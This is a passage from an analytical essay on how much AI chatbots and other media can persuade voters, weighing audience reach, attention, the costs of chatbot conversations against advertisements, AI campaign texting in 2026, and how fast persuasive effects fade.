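Tappin's argument is about digital content such as posts and advertisements. Conversations with an AI might be an exception if some conversational persuaders were vastly better than others, but the experiments so far don't suggest that they are. In the comparison with human experts, the AI had less than three times the effect of random members of the public. One standard deviation among the six groups of persuaders is a factor of about 1.4, a little less than the 1.6 for campaign advertisements. Group averages hide differences between individual persuaders, so the true spread is probably wider, but it would need to be enormously wider to match the spread in audience sizes.

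Improvements to the AI itself have also had modest effects compared with differences in audience size. Hackenburg and colleagues report that post-training, which made the largest difference in the 707-issue experiments, increased persuasiveness by at most 51%. Agreement scales also have a maximum, so if one persuader already shifts people by several points, another cannot shift them a hundred times as far.

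The comparison changes for conversations and advertisements, because people in ordinary life can ignore an advertisement, while a conversation requires them to take part. Hewitt and colleagues estimated that, in the 2020 races below the presidency, an advertisement's effect in the field was about a hundredth of its effect in a survey, or 0.015 percentage points instead of 1.5. They attributed the gap to differences in how people see the advertisement, the fading of its effect over time and other factors.

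At that rate, an advertisement that reaches a million people gains about 150 votes. This is roughly in line with Coppock, Green and Porter (2022), who ran a randomised field experiment with digital advertisements shown more than 1.1 million times. They found only a small effect on the Democratic share of the vote, measured by precinct.

Suppose, by contrast, that a conversation with an AI changed 2 votes in every 100. It would take 7,500 conversations to gain the same 150 votes. The effect per person would be about 130 times that of the advertisement, a gap as wide as the differences in audience size that Tappin describes. Most of this gap would come from people paying closer attention for longer, not from better arguments, so it is consistent with his view. But a persuader with a small audience could compete with one whose audience is a hundred times larger, provided the small audience takes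 part in the conversation.

The assumption of 2 votes in 100 is generous because it makes no allowance for the difference between an experiment and ordinary life. It also ignores what people would have done without the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that no one can work out the net effect of AI persuasion on a society without knowing how often it replaces other persuasion. If the 7,500 people would otherwise have talked to an equally convincing canvasser for the same candidate, the AI would gain no extra votes.

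## What limits the audience of mass media

Anyone who wants to persuade a whole country has to compete for people's free time. Americans average 5 hours and 10 minutes of leisure a day, and spend 2 hours and 37 minutes of it watching video, 35 minutes socialising and 24 minutes gaming (Rijo, *VAB finds video holds 51% of US leisure time*, 2026). These figures come from VAB, a trade body for video advertising with an interest in making video look important, but official figures from Turkey are fairly close. People there average 4 hours and 34 minutes of leisure a day and spend 39.5% of it, or about 1 hour and 48 minutes, on television and video (Oruç, *Erkekler boş zamanını oyuna, kadınlar sanat ve hobiye ayırdı*, 2026).

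Surveys of media use can give much higher totals because they count overlapping activities separately. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) describes an Ampere Analysis study in which the average British or American adult spends 11 hours a day with media. An hour of using a phone in front of the television counts as two hours in that total. A third of YouTube users said they put it on when they wanted something in the background, so a good deal of this time involves little attention.

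People spend much less time deliberately looking for information. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Felix Simon (2026) estimates that they do this for 30 to 60 minutes a day, which presumably has to cover health, shopping and sport as well as politics. The average conversation in the 707-issue experiments lasted nine minutes, or 15% to 30% of that time. One campaign might get nine minutes from a person once, but twenty campaigns would need three hours, which is all the time the person spends looking for information over three to six days.

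Simon concludes that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and he thinks shifting a view they already hold is harder still. He therefore sees attention as one of several bottlenecks. A persuader can also try to reach people during the hours they spend on entertainment, so political content isn't limited to the 30 to 60 minutes. For a few decades, television did this almost automatically.

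### What happens when people have more choice

In the 1960s and 1970s, most American homes received only a few channels, and the big networks all showed their news at about the same time in the early evening, so people who just wanted to watch television at that hour saw the news. *Post-Broadcast Democracy*, a 2007 book by the political scientist Markus Prior, describes how cable and the internet ended this. Access to the new media was associated with more political knowledge and higher turnout among people who preferred news, and with less knowledge and lower turnout among those who preferred entertainment.

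A persuader who looks only at total news viewing can fail to notice that most of the audience has almost stopped watching. In an invented example, 30 of every 100 viewers like news and 70 don't. With few channels, the 30 watch 40 minutes of news a day and the 70 watch 20 minutes because nothing else is on. With hundreds of channels, the 30 watch 80 minutes and the 70 watch 2. The total falls only from 2,600 minutes to 2,540, but the 70 now account for under 6% of it instead of 54%.

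Prior could not assign cable television at random, so his account relies on comparing people who were similar in other ways. Experiments in Kevin Arceneaux and Martin Johnson's 2013 book *Changing Minds or Changing Channels?* support his account. Partisan news programmes had weaker effects on groups who could switch to entertainment than on groups who had to watch. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues also note in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024) that media effects may be limited when people can opt out of news altogether.

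Their review is mainly about false and extreme content online, where a small minority of people accounts for most of the exposure:

| Content | Period | Group | Share of all exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian influence accounts on Twitter | 2016 election | 1% of users | 70% |
| Links to dubious websites on Twitter | During and just after the 2016 campaign | 1% of users | 80% |
| Extremist channels on YouTube | July to December 2020 | 6.3% of users | 79.8% |
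| Vaccine-sceptical content | 2016 to 2019 | Under 1% of Americans | 85% |

Budak and colleagues find that most of these people have strong reasons to look for such content, and many already hold extreme views. A persuader who reaches only them has a small audience with little room to move further in the same direction.

A message can get many views and still take up very little of anyone's attention. The 20 most viewed Facebook posts in the United States in the first quarter of 2023 got 776.3 million views in total, or 0.04% of all views on the platform there. That implies about 2 trillion views overall, or more than 8,000 in three months for each of the 233 million American users in the vaccine study. About three of those 8,000 were of a top-20 post. Facebook also reported that posts from Russia's Internet Research Agency had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election.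 Those posts made up an estimated 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds, or one item in 25,000, so most of the people they reached can have spent very little time on them.

Most of these studies classify whole websites as trustworthy or not, and they usually lack data on what people see inside apps and on their phones, so their estimates could be too high or too low. The pattern also does not hold for everything that misleads people. For example, many of the stories discouraging vaccination on Facebook came from mainstream outlets, and people could come across them without looking for them.

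### Why cheaper messages do not bring a larger audience

Generative AI makes it much cheaper to write, film and translate messages, but at the prices Hewitt and colleagues assumed for a Senate campaign, the savings would add little to the campaign's influence. If an advertisement cost nothing to make, a $5 million campaign could spend the savings on airtime and gain 75 votes on top of the 25,000 it already gains. A campaign that tests ten advertisements would save more, but it would still spend most of its money on showing the one that tested best.

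Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, make the same argument about misinformation. They reason that a greater supply increases consumption only if people want more than they can already find. False stories are already cheap to make and usually free to read, and many go unnoticed. People everywhere can find conspiracy theories online, but the theories are more popular in more corrupt countries, which suggests that demand matters more than supply. They conclude that the cost of reaching people remains a bottleneck that AI does little to remove.

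Better-quality falsehoods would not easily change this, because most people get their news from a few mainstream sources and would never see them. AI can also make reliable content more appealing. Citing earlier work by Alberto Acerbi and colleagues, they say that AI would have to boost misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as reliable content before misinformation gained overall. They acknowledge that nearly all their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media.

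The argument is weaker where AI-generated content has little competition. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) accept that such content could have more impact on subjects that few messages address, but they see no reason why it would do better there than content made by people. For instance, if no newspaper covers a local ballot measure, even a modest number of articles might be most of what a voter finds.

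AI also changes more than the volume of messages. *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* calls distribution the real bottleneck, but a reader objected in a comment that AI can tailor its messages to each recipient and keep interacting with them. The British experiments support the point about interaction better than the point about tailoring, but a conversation also takes more of the recipient's time than a leaflet.

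The 2024 elections were an early test of these predictions. Simon and Altay conclude that the large effects many people feared did not happen, and that other influences, such as politicians' willingness to lie and break norms, mattered far more. They point out that voters were already overwhelmed with messages. American campaigns alone spent more than $15 billion over the election cycle.

The outcome is consistent with their explanation but doesn't prove it, because AI-generated messages would have had little effect either if hardly anyone saw them or if many people saw them and were not convinced. Campaigns also had weaker models in 2024 than they have now, and less practice using them. But two weeks after the November 2026 midterms, Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, still saw no evidence of AI persuasion in the real world, although a small effect on votes would be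 hard to detect.

In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, which has not yet been peer reviewed, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) expect most people to keep consuming relatively little political news even when they use AI widely. They think cheap production will matter most to groups that previously lacked the staff or money to produce content or to monitor other people's. They also warn that states could build their preferred narratives into the AI systems they control. A state that did this would not have to attract an audience, because people would already be using the system for other things.

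### How a channel's position changed votes

People also watch whatever is easy to find, and the spread of Fox News let economists measure the consequences. The conservative channel started in October 1996, and by November 2000 cable companies had added it in about 20% of American towns. In *The Fox News Effect* (2007), Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan compared 9,256 towns. After they accounted for differences between towns and their cable systems, which towns had the channel seemed to be largely a matter of chance.

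Between 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with Fox News than in towns without it. Only about 35% of households could receive the channel, so the national effect was smaller, at around 200,000 votes. That was still far more than George W. Bush's 537-vote margin in Florida, which decided the presidency.

A change in a town's vote does not show how persuasive the channel was, because most residents did not watch it. DellaVigna and Kaplan therefore calculated a persuasion rate, which DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow later used to compare many kinds of persuasion in a 2010 review:

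persuasion rate = (difference in outcome ÷ difference in exposure) ÷ (1 − share who would have done it anyway)

The first division gives the effect per person exposed. The second adjusts for people who could not be persuaded because they were already going to do what was asked. In an experiment by Alan Gerber and Donald Green, one of the studies in the review, canvassers visited homes to encourage people to vote. Turnout was 47.2% among the people they tried to visit and 44.8% in the control group, a difference of 2.4 percentage points. But the canvassers spoke to only 27.9% of the people on their list, so the effect per person contacted was 2.4 ÷ 0.279, or 8.6 points. Since 55.2% of people would not have voted without a visit, the persuasion rate was 8.6 ÷ 0.552, or about 15.6% of the non-voters the canvassers spoke to.

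For Fox News, the estimate ran from 3% to 28% of viewers, depending on how the researchers measured the audience. Suppose the channel raised a town's Republican share by 0.5 points from a starting level of 50%. If 5% of residents started watching, the effect per viewer was 10 points and the persuasion rate was 20%. If a looser definition counted 20% of residents as viewers, the same votes would give a persuasion rate of 5%. The measured change in votes is the same in both cases, so the channel's total influence is much less uncertain than its power to persuade each viewer.

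Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu's *Bias in Cable News* (2017) studied a smaller difference between towns, the channel number cable companies gave Fox News. People watch channels with low numbers more, apparently because they reach them sooner when flipping through. Fox News's number was unrelated to local characteristics that predict viewing and voting. It was also unrelated to how much local satellite subscribers watched Fox News, so cable companies probably didn't give it a low number where people already liked it.

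Where a lower channel number led people to watch Fox News for an extra 2.5 minutes a week, the Republican vote share was 0.3 points higher. The effect may seem large because the 2.5 minutes is an average that includes many people who did not watch at all. For example, one person in fifty might have watched for about two extra hours a week. Martin and Yurukoglu also modeled how viewers choose channels and how their views then change. Using this model, they estimated that without Fox News, the Republican share would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. The 2008 estimate is much less certain than the 0.3-point difference, because it depends on the model and assumes that no similar channel would have taken Fox's place.

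Both studies are good evidence that exposure matters, because the national channel showed the same programmes everywhere and only its availability or position differed. They also show a limit to the argument from demand, since some people who would not have sought out Fox News watched it when they came across it, and it changed how some of them voted. Fox News gained these viewers through the decisions of cable companies, without having to win over each one separately.

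### Whether messages spread from person to person

A message can reach people beyond its original audience if that audience passes it on. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet studied voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential election and suggested that much political influence worked this way. In their two-step flow, ideas often go from radio and newspapers to "opinion leaders", people whose friends and neighbours listen to them on politics, and then from these leaders to people who are less interested. If they are right, some of the viewers who switched to entertainment could still hear the news at work or at dinner.

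How much this adds depends on how many new people each recipient tells. If the average is *r*, and *r* is less than 1:

total audience = original audience ÷ (1 − *r*)

With an *r* of 0.1, a message that starts with 100,000 people eventually reaches about 111,000. With 0.5 it reaches 200,000, and with 0.9 it reaches a million, so a persuader who could raise *r* close to 1 would hardly need mass media. At 1 or above, a message keeps spreading until it runs out of new people, as an epidemic does.

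Online data suggest that products and content rarely spread far from person to person. In *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (2012), Sharad Goel, Duncan Watts and Daniel Goldstein traced how they spread in seven online settings, including games and microblogs. The vast majority of cascades, the chains that form when one person takes something up from another, were small and ended within one step of the person who started them. Longer chains accounted for a tiny fraction of adoptions.

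In 2016, Goel, Watts and two colleagues examined about a billion cascades on Twitter and found that some popular items spread through long chains of people. But the number of people an item reached depended largely on its biggest single broadcast, when one account passed it to many followers at once. Much of what people call viral has therefore spread roughly as a television programme does, and a persuader without a large following needs help from someone who has one.

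These studies followed links and products online, so they would miss a conversation over dinner. David Nickerson tested that kind of influence in *Is Voting Contagious?* (2008). Canvassers visited households with two registered voters and urged whoever answered the door to vote. About 60% of the effect on that person passed to the other member of the household, so for every 100 people persuaded to vote by such a visit, about 60 more would vote without a further visit. This additional effect is substantial, but it occurred between people who live together, and there is no reason to expect 60% of it to pass on again to the neighbours.

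The Fox News estimates already include some second-hand influence, because they compare the votes of whole towns. If viewers persuaded friends who never watched, the friends' votes would also count towards the channel's effect. The true persuasion rate among viewers would then be lower than the estimate, but the total influence would be the same.

### Small audiences with a lot of power

A persuader may not need a mass audience if a small one includes party leaders, journalists or officials. These people can pass an idea on to the public or act on it themselves, and the two cases have different implications for the claim about exposure.

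A persuader who lacks an audience can reach one through journalists who pass on the idea. Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White measured the effect of such coverage in an experiment published in *Science* in 2017. They recruited 48 mostly small American news outlets and had groups of them publish articles on a chosen subject in randomly chosen weeks. Over the following week, the articles increased the number of Twitter posts about that policy area by a total of about 63% of a normal day's volume. A few editors can thus affect what a country discusses, though the experiment provides less evidence about what people conclude from the discussion.

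The source also affects whether people believe a message. Simon and Altay argue that a low-quality video shot on an old phone will have far more impact if the BBC shares it than a polished video from an ordinary user, because people trust the BBC to have checked it. Using AI to improve a video's quality would hardly give an ordinary user the same credibility.

Political leaders have large audiences too, and their positions help voters who know little about politics to form opinions. But Simon and Altay cite evidence that people stop following their party when its position conflicts too strongly with their own interests or views. People also still respond to arguments and to a policy's content when they know where their party stands. Persuading a leader may be an efficient way to reach the leader's followers, but it does not guarantee that they will agree, and the total effect on the public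 still depends on how much of the public hears the leader's message.

Influence does not require a large audience when officials can act on an idea themselves. Suppose that 49 members of a parliament of 100 support a bill. A persuader who wins over two more can change the law for 50 million people, even if the public never hears the argument. The formula for total influence would record a change of only two. A persuasive AI could therefore still have substantial political influence even if limited exposure makes mass persuasion difficult. This exception matters more for concerns about what governments do than for concerns about how people vote.

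Powerful people are hard to reach because many others want to influence them and they have staff to turn most of those people away. In a field experiment that Joshua Kalla and David Broockman published in 2016, a political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members. All of these members had donated to campaigns, but the organisation told only some of the offices, chosen at random, about the donations. Senior policymakers in those offices made themselves available three to four times as often as those in the other offices.

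## What it takes to get someone into a political conversation with a chatbot

A campaign can show an advertisement to people who never asked for it, but a chatbot can't have a conversation with someone who doesn't reply. Chen and colleagues, who applied Zaller's two steps to chatbots, measured what it costs to get that reply. They released their study as a preprint in May 2025, and the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* has since published it, as Hedrih (2026) reports in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* They first compared chatbots with videos on a paid audience, then estimated what each would cost a campaign that had to find its own audience.

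### Equal effects on a paid audience

For the first experiment, in December 2024, Chen and colleagues recruited 5,198 participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. One group watched a three-minute video in which a teacher explained why he thought illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the policy with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The teacher's video was a demanding comparison for the chatbot because the researchers had picked it for its large effect in earlier research.

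The chatbot's instructions drew largely on training materials for human canvassers. The chatbot had to keep each reply to 60 words, ask what the person thought and respond to their emotions. It also had rebuttals to common objections. In the median conversation, the chatbot wrote 258 words and the participant about 100.

Immediately afterwards, support for the policy was 15.5 percentage points higher among people who had talked to the chatbot than in the control group, and 15.7 points higher among people who had watched the video of the teacher. Five weeks later, when 3,412 of the participants answered the questions again, the effects had fallen to 6.9 and 7.0 points.

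The chatbot told about half of its partners that it was an AI and the rest that it was Nicole, a teacher from El Paso. This made no detectable difference to its effect.

The second experiment, in March 2025, had 5,267 participants and used real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds and a newer model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The chatbot did a little better than the advertisement on the minimum wage (12.5 points against 9.7), worse on which restrooms transgender people should use (6.0 against 9.8), and about the same on college fees (20.3 against 19.1). Averaged over the three issues, the two were within 0.1 points of each other.

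That tie is now out of date. In the 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues, newer chatbots had about one and a half times the effect of an advertisement on college fees. They also wrote much more, with a median of 614 words a conversation in one experiment and 757 in the other. But the benchmark doesn't update the estimated cost of finding people to talk to, so the 2025 figures are still the ones to examine.

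### The price of a conversation

The cost calculation is a single division:

cost per persuaded voter = cost per contact ÷ effect per person

A contact is either one showing of an advertisement or one conversation. Chen and colleagues assumed that both methods have a lasting effect of 5 percentage points (0.05) on a paid audience. This is close to the average effect across the first experiment's three policy questions after five weeks. Using the 7-point effect on the college fees question alone would lower every cost given below by about 30% and leave the ranking unchanged.

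They then reduced the advertisement's effect to allow for the forced exposure. They asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would survive if the video ran on YouTube as an advertisement that viewers can't skip. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues chose 1%, because real campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to be overconfident about persuasion. That left an effect of 0.05 points, or one person in 2,000. Practitioners put the price of such advertisements in the 2024 election at $50 per 1,000 showings, or 5 cents each:

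$0.05 ÷ 0.0005 = $100 per persuaded voter

The researchers tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to the chatbot. They first spent $199.74 on Meta advertisements inviting people to chat. This produced 55 conversations in which the person typed at least one message, at $3.63 each, plus 5 cents each to run the model. They then offered a $1 gift card, spending $96.35 on advertisements and $168 on the cards, and got 102 such conversations for $2.64 each, including the cost of running the model. Finally, they estimated that a conversation with someone recruited through Prolific costs about $2.39.

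| Method | Cost per contact | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta recruits | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta recruits offered $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

A "persuaded voter" here is one additional supporter of a policy. Chen and colleagues also call this a vote, but they did not measure how anyone voted.

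In the first Meta campaign, 99% of the money was spent on getting people to the conversation and 1% on the conversation itself. A free chatbot would have lowered the cost per persuaded voter from $74 to $73. If the same advertising money had led twice as many people to start a conversation, the cost would have fallen to about $37.

Most people who showed interest dropped out before typing a message. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and produced 650 clicks, but only 55 of those clicks (about 8%) led to a typed message. The gift card attracted people who wanted the dollar. Of the 248 people who took the survey, 59% typed nothing to the chatbot, and at least 66 of the 168 gift cards must have gone to people in that group.

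Counting a single message as a conversation is also generous. Only 73 of the people offered $1 sent two or more messages, and including only them raises the cost per persuaded voter from $53 to $73.

Chen and colleagues were more concerned about scale than price. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 supporters and have nobody left to recruit there. Meta has a far larger audience, but of the 8,253 people who saw the paid offer, only 73 (0.9%) had a conversation of at least two messages. If the same share of 130 million adults did so, there would be about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 new supporters. At the same prices, this would cost a little over $4 million. An American presidential campaign could easily afford that, but it couldn't easily buy a higher response rate. Even 0.9% may be too high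 an estimate for a campaign, because a university ran the advertisements and people tend to respond more to universities than to other sponsors.

### How the ranking depends on one assumption

Chen and colleagues assumed that an advertisement loses 99% of its effect outside the laboratory and that a conversation with a chatbot loses none. They acknowledge that the first assumption is conservative and that the second could overstate what chatbots achieve. Together, the assumptions make chatbots look about as cheap as they plausibly could relative to advertising, which is a reasonable precaution when assessing whether AI is dangerous but a poor basis for concluding that chatbots are cheaper.

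With the median expert's answer instead of the lowest, the advertisement's effect is fourteen times as large:

5 points × 0.14 = 0.7 points

$0.05 ÷ 0.007 = about $7 per persuaded voter

The advertisement now costs roughly a seventh to a tenth as much as the chatbot. The last column below shows what happens if a conversation also loses part of its effect outside the laboratory:

| Share of laboratory effect that survives | Advertisement | Chatbot, if it keeps its whole effect | Chatbot, if it keeps the same share |
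|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (lowest expert) | $100 | $48 to $74 | $4,780 to $7,360 |
| 2% | $50 | $48 to $74 | $2,390 to $3,680 |
| 14% (median expert) | $7 | $48 to $74 | $341 to $526 |
| 60% (highest expert) | $1.67 | $48 to $74 | $80 to $123 |

An advertisement becomes cheaper per persuaded voter than even the Prolific conversations once it keeps more than about 2% of its effect. The price of the advertisement matters as much as the share of its effect that remains, and here too Chen and colleagues used the figure least favourable to advertising. In Google's own data, 1,000 showings cost $2.70 to $8.10. At those prices, an advertisement that kept only 1% of its effect would cost $5 to $16 per persuaded voter.

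The 1% matches Hewitt and colleagues' estimate for the 2020 races below the presidency. But that estimate is for votes, and conversations with an AI also change opinions of candidates less than they change opinions of policies. A campaign that uses the 1% because it wants votes should therefore also expect less than 5 points from its chatbot.

Chen and colleagues also make the advertisement look slightly worse than it should. They asked experts how much of the immediate effect would remain one day after viewing, then applied the answer to the effect after five weeks, which counts any fading on the first day twice.

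The disagreement is about how much more of its effect a conversation keeps outside the laboratory than an advertisement does. The two had equal effects on a paid audience, but a conversation costs 48 to 74 times as much as a showing, so it must keep a share of its effect 48 to 74 times as large to achieve as much for the same money. If advertisements keep 1% of their effect, conversations must keep 48% to 74% of theirs. If advertisements keep 14%, even conversations that kept their full effect would fall short.

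Conversations probably lose less of their effect, since someone typing replies is paying at least some attention, but they are still likely to lose some. Chen and colleagues compared transcripts and found that people recruited through Prolific were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those recruited through Meta. The 5-point effect comes entirely from Prolific participants.

Making the model more persuasive would help less than making recruitment cheaper. If the newer models' advantage over advertisements lasts, and their lasting effect is 7.5 points instead of 5, the chatbot costs $32 to $49 per persuaded voter, still at least four times the $7 for advertisements. To match $7 through persuasiveness alone, it would need a lasting effect of 33 to 52 points. With a lasting effect of 5 points, it could match $7 if each conversation cost about 36 cents. A campaign that has to recruit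 strangers can't get the cost that low, though it may be possible for an assistant that people already open for their own reasons.

Under the same assumptions, the YouTube advertisement would gain 65,000 supporters at 1% and 910,000 at 14% if 130 million adults each saw it once, compared with 57,000 from Meta conversations.

### Text messages in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns have been trying AI conversations with real voters for several years. *Congressional candidate's voter outreach tool is latest AI experiment* (Swenson, December 2023) described Ashley, a chatbot that telephoned voters for Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania. In a test, Ashley answered questions about the candidate's positions accurately but gave false information when the conversation went off topic.

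By 2026, campaigns were using text messages to start conversations between voters and chatbots. In almost all cases a person writes and sends the first message, and the AI takes over if the recipient answers, according to a Republican strategist in KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026). Convos, a company that sells the service, worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and hoped to work with over 100 in 2026. By July it had about half that many.

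Shortly before the election, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported how often these texts lead to conversations. Vector Political, a firm that runs AI texting for Democrats, said it had sent over 3 million texts and had over 35,000 conversations, or about 1.2%. The campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, said it sent 23,000 texts and had back-and-forth conversations with about 400 people, or 1.7%. Both have a stake in the results, since Vector sells the service and Parsi had to defend a decision he found difficult. Neither has an obvious reason to understate its response rate, so the true rates are unlikely to be much higher.

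Vector's claims about how long people stay deserve more suspicion. Its partner Marty Santalucia told CBS News that 10% to 20% of the people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. In July, he had given KERA News the same percentages for people who exchange ten or more texts. People can spread ten texts over an hour while mostly doing something else, so an hour of texting may involve only a few minutes of attention. He also said in July that 5% to 10% of people respond. At that rate, 2.5 million texts would get replies from at least 125,000 people, but Vector counted only 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Most replies apparently don't lead to a conversation, perhaps because many are requests to stop.

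Conversations at this rate persuade few people, even on the generous assumption that each has the 5-point lasting effect from the Prolific experiment. Vector's 35,000 conversations would have gained about 1,750 supporters across all its clients, and Parsi's 400 would have gained 20.

Ordinary campaign texts can work without a reply. Northeastern Global News' *text messages get out the vote* (2026) describes a field experiment during the 2018 midterms that enrolled about 7.1 million people in more than two dozen states. The texts raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or 2.5 extra voters per 1,000 people, according to Northeastern University's *political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds*. By the calculation above, AI conversations would gain 0.6 to 0.9 supporters per 1,000 texts. The comparison is rough because getting a supporter to vote is different from changing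 someone's opinion, and voters have received many more political texts since 2018. An AI campaign might do both if its opening text also reminds people to vote.

Even if these chatbots persuade hardly anyone, they help campaigns decide where to spend the time of candidates and volunteers. Convos scores each person from 0 (despises the candidate) to 100 (ready to volunteer), and campaigns use the scores to decide whom to contact again. Any persuasion may happen in that later conversation with a person. Parsi, for example, called many of the people the system had marked as strongly disagreeing with him.

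Jessica Alter, whose organisation Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, told KERA News that political texts worked until campaigns overused them, and that AI is "not best used to, like, rescue channels that people already hate". One voter in Cleveland described getting up to five texts a day. If AI makes texting look more productive and campaigns send more texts as a result, each one will face more competition for voters' attention.

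### Why the people who reply are different

Someone who answers a campaign's text may already like the candidate, be angry with them, or have a free evening. Campaigns would most like to persuade undecided people who rarely think about politics, but these people are probably among the least likely to answer. Suppose 17 people in 1,000 reply, of whom 10 already support the candidate, 4 are firmly opposed and 3 are undecided. Even a chatbot that won over all three undecided people would gain only 3 supporters per 1,000 texts.

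The difference could also help the chatbot if the people who reply are unusually open to discussion. Santalucia described a woman who, after a long exchange, told the chatbot about coming to terms with her parents' racism and said she had never told anyone before. But a vendor selected this story from tens of thousands of conversations, and it shows how freely she talked, not whether she changed her mind.

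Comparing people who replied with people who didn't cannot show whether the conversation changed opinions, because the two groups would have differed without it. A campaign could instead choose at random who receives the texts and compare everyone on the two lists, whether they replied or not. But so few people reply that the effect would be hard to detect. With a 1.7% reply rate and a 5-point effect on those who reply, the average difference between the lists would be 0.085 percentage points. If opinion was evenly split, a researcher would need over 5 million people on each list to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Each list alone would be larger than the whole 2018 texting experiment.

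A cheaper design is to wait until people reply and then randomly assign them either a persuasive conversation or one about something unrelated. Detecting the same 5-point effect would then require only about 3,100 people who reply, or roughly 185,000 texts. Vector has had more than ten times that many conversations. The researchers would still have to persuade participants to answer a survey afterwards. The result would apply only to people who reply, but those are the only people a texting chatbot can talk to.

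*Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents* (Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues, 2026, in *Research & Politics*) reports a test closer to the conditions of a campaign than most survey experiments. The researchers used a chatbot on social media to reduce prejudice against transgender people. They modelled it on deep canvassing, in which canvassers hold long, sympathetic conversations at people's doors. They chose a chatbot partly because door-to-door canvassing is expensive and cannot feasibly reach many groups. The midterm figures from Vector and Parsi's campaign, by contrast, have no control group, so they are evidence about who takes part but not about persuasion.

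### How people judge AI outreach

People's dislike of AI might keep them from replying. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, tested this with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. They asked each person to name a political issue that mattered to them, then described outreach from a campaign on the other side of it. They randomly varied whether the description mentioned a human campaigner or an AI chatbot, and whether the stated aim was to inform or to persuade.

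On a seven-point scale, participants rated AI outreach about 0.6 points less acceptable than human outreach. They also saw it as less beneficial and more of a threat to their freedom, thought worse of the organisation behind it, and were more inclined to avoid campaigns in future. But they were just as willing to take part in either. The difference in willingness was 0.02 points in the United States and 0.03 in Britain, neither distinguishable from zero.

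Average willingness was below the midpoint of 4 for both, at 3.6 in the United States and 3.8 in Britain. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that people were already so reluctant to talk to the other side about an issue they cared about that AI had little room to lower their willingness. AI might therefore still lower it when the campaign is on the person's own side or the issue matters less to them. The experiment also measured reactions to a description, and someone who says they might take part could still ignore a text from an unknown number.

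If the result holds in practice, a campaign that tracks only its reply counts could lose people's trust without noticing. This is a particular risk for a method that depends on voluntary contact, because people who decide to avoid campaigns will be harder to reach next time by any method. Disclosure laws will make the use of AI harder to overlook. California and North Dakota already require campaigns to tell people in the first message that they are texting with a virtual assistant, although most states have no such rule.

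The effect of AI on willingness to talk may also differ between people. In Britain, participants who usually avoid political conversations responded relatively better to the idea of a chatbot than to the idea of a human campaigner. The American results leaned the same way but were not statistically significant. Alter, despite her doubts about texting, told CBS News that some voters who don't want a stranger at the door may be willing to talk to a chatbot. If so, AI outreach could reach people whom canvassers miss, even if few people agree to talk overall.

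## What repeated contact adds and how fast effects fade

Most of the effects described so far come from a single contact, such as one advertisement or one conversation. But people return to the same channels, apps and websites every day, so a persuader with a regular audience might have much more influence than single-contact experiments suggest. The difference depends on how much of each effect lasts until the next contact.

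### A simple model of accumulation

Suppose a message reaches the same people once a week. The simplest model is:

this week's effect = retained share × last week's effect + new push

The push is what one contact adds. The effect builds up until people lose as much each week as the new message adds, which happens at:

long-run effect = push ÷ (1 − retained share)

If a weekly push adds 0.1 points and people retain 90% of the effect from one week to the next, the effect settles at 0.1 ÷ 0.1, or 1 point. If they retain only 50%, it settles at 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2 points. With the same audience and message, the slower fading makes the effect five times as large.

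An effect that fades slowly also takes longer to reach its maximum. After eight weeks, the first campaign's effect would be only 0.57 points of an eventual 1 point, while the second's would already be about at its maximum of 0.2 points. Both figures are for opinion just after a contact. With 50% retained, the second campaign's effect falls from 0.2 to 0.1 points before the next message arrives, so a campaign whose effects fade quickly gains most from contacts just before people vote.

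The model assumes that the same share of the effect fades every week, which the evidence on fading contradicts. It also assumes that the tenth message adds as much as the first, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

### How much is left after a month and after ten

David Rand told AFP (carried by Free Malaysia Today) that around half of the persuasive effect of AI conversations remained after a month in Britain and a third in the United States. The researchers' own figures for Britain are a little lower. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month in their experiments on 707 issues. The chatbot that argued about college fees kept 45% of its effect after five weeks.

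If effects faded by the same proportion each week, these figures would mean that people retain about 78% to 85% of an effect from one week to the next. Weekly contact would then eventually produce 4.5 to 7 times the effect of a single contact.

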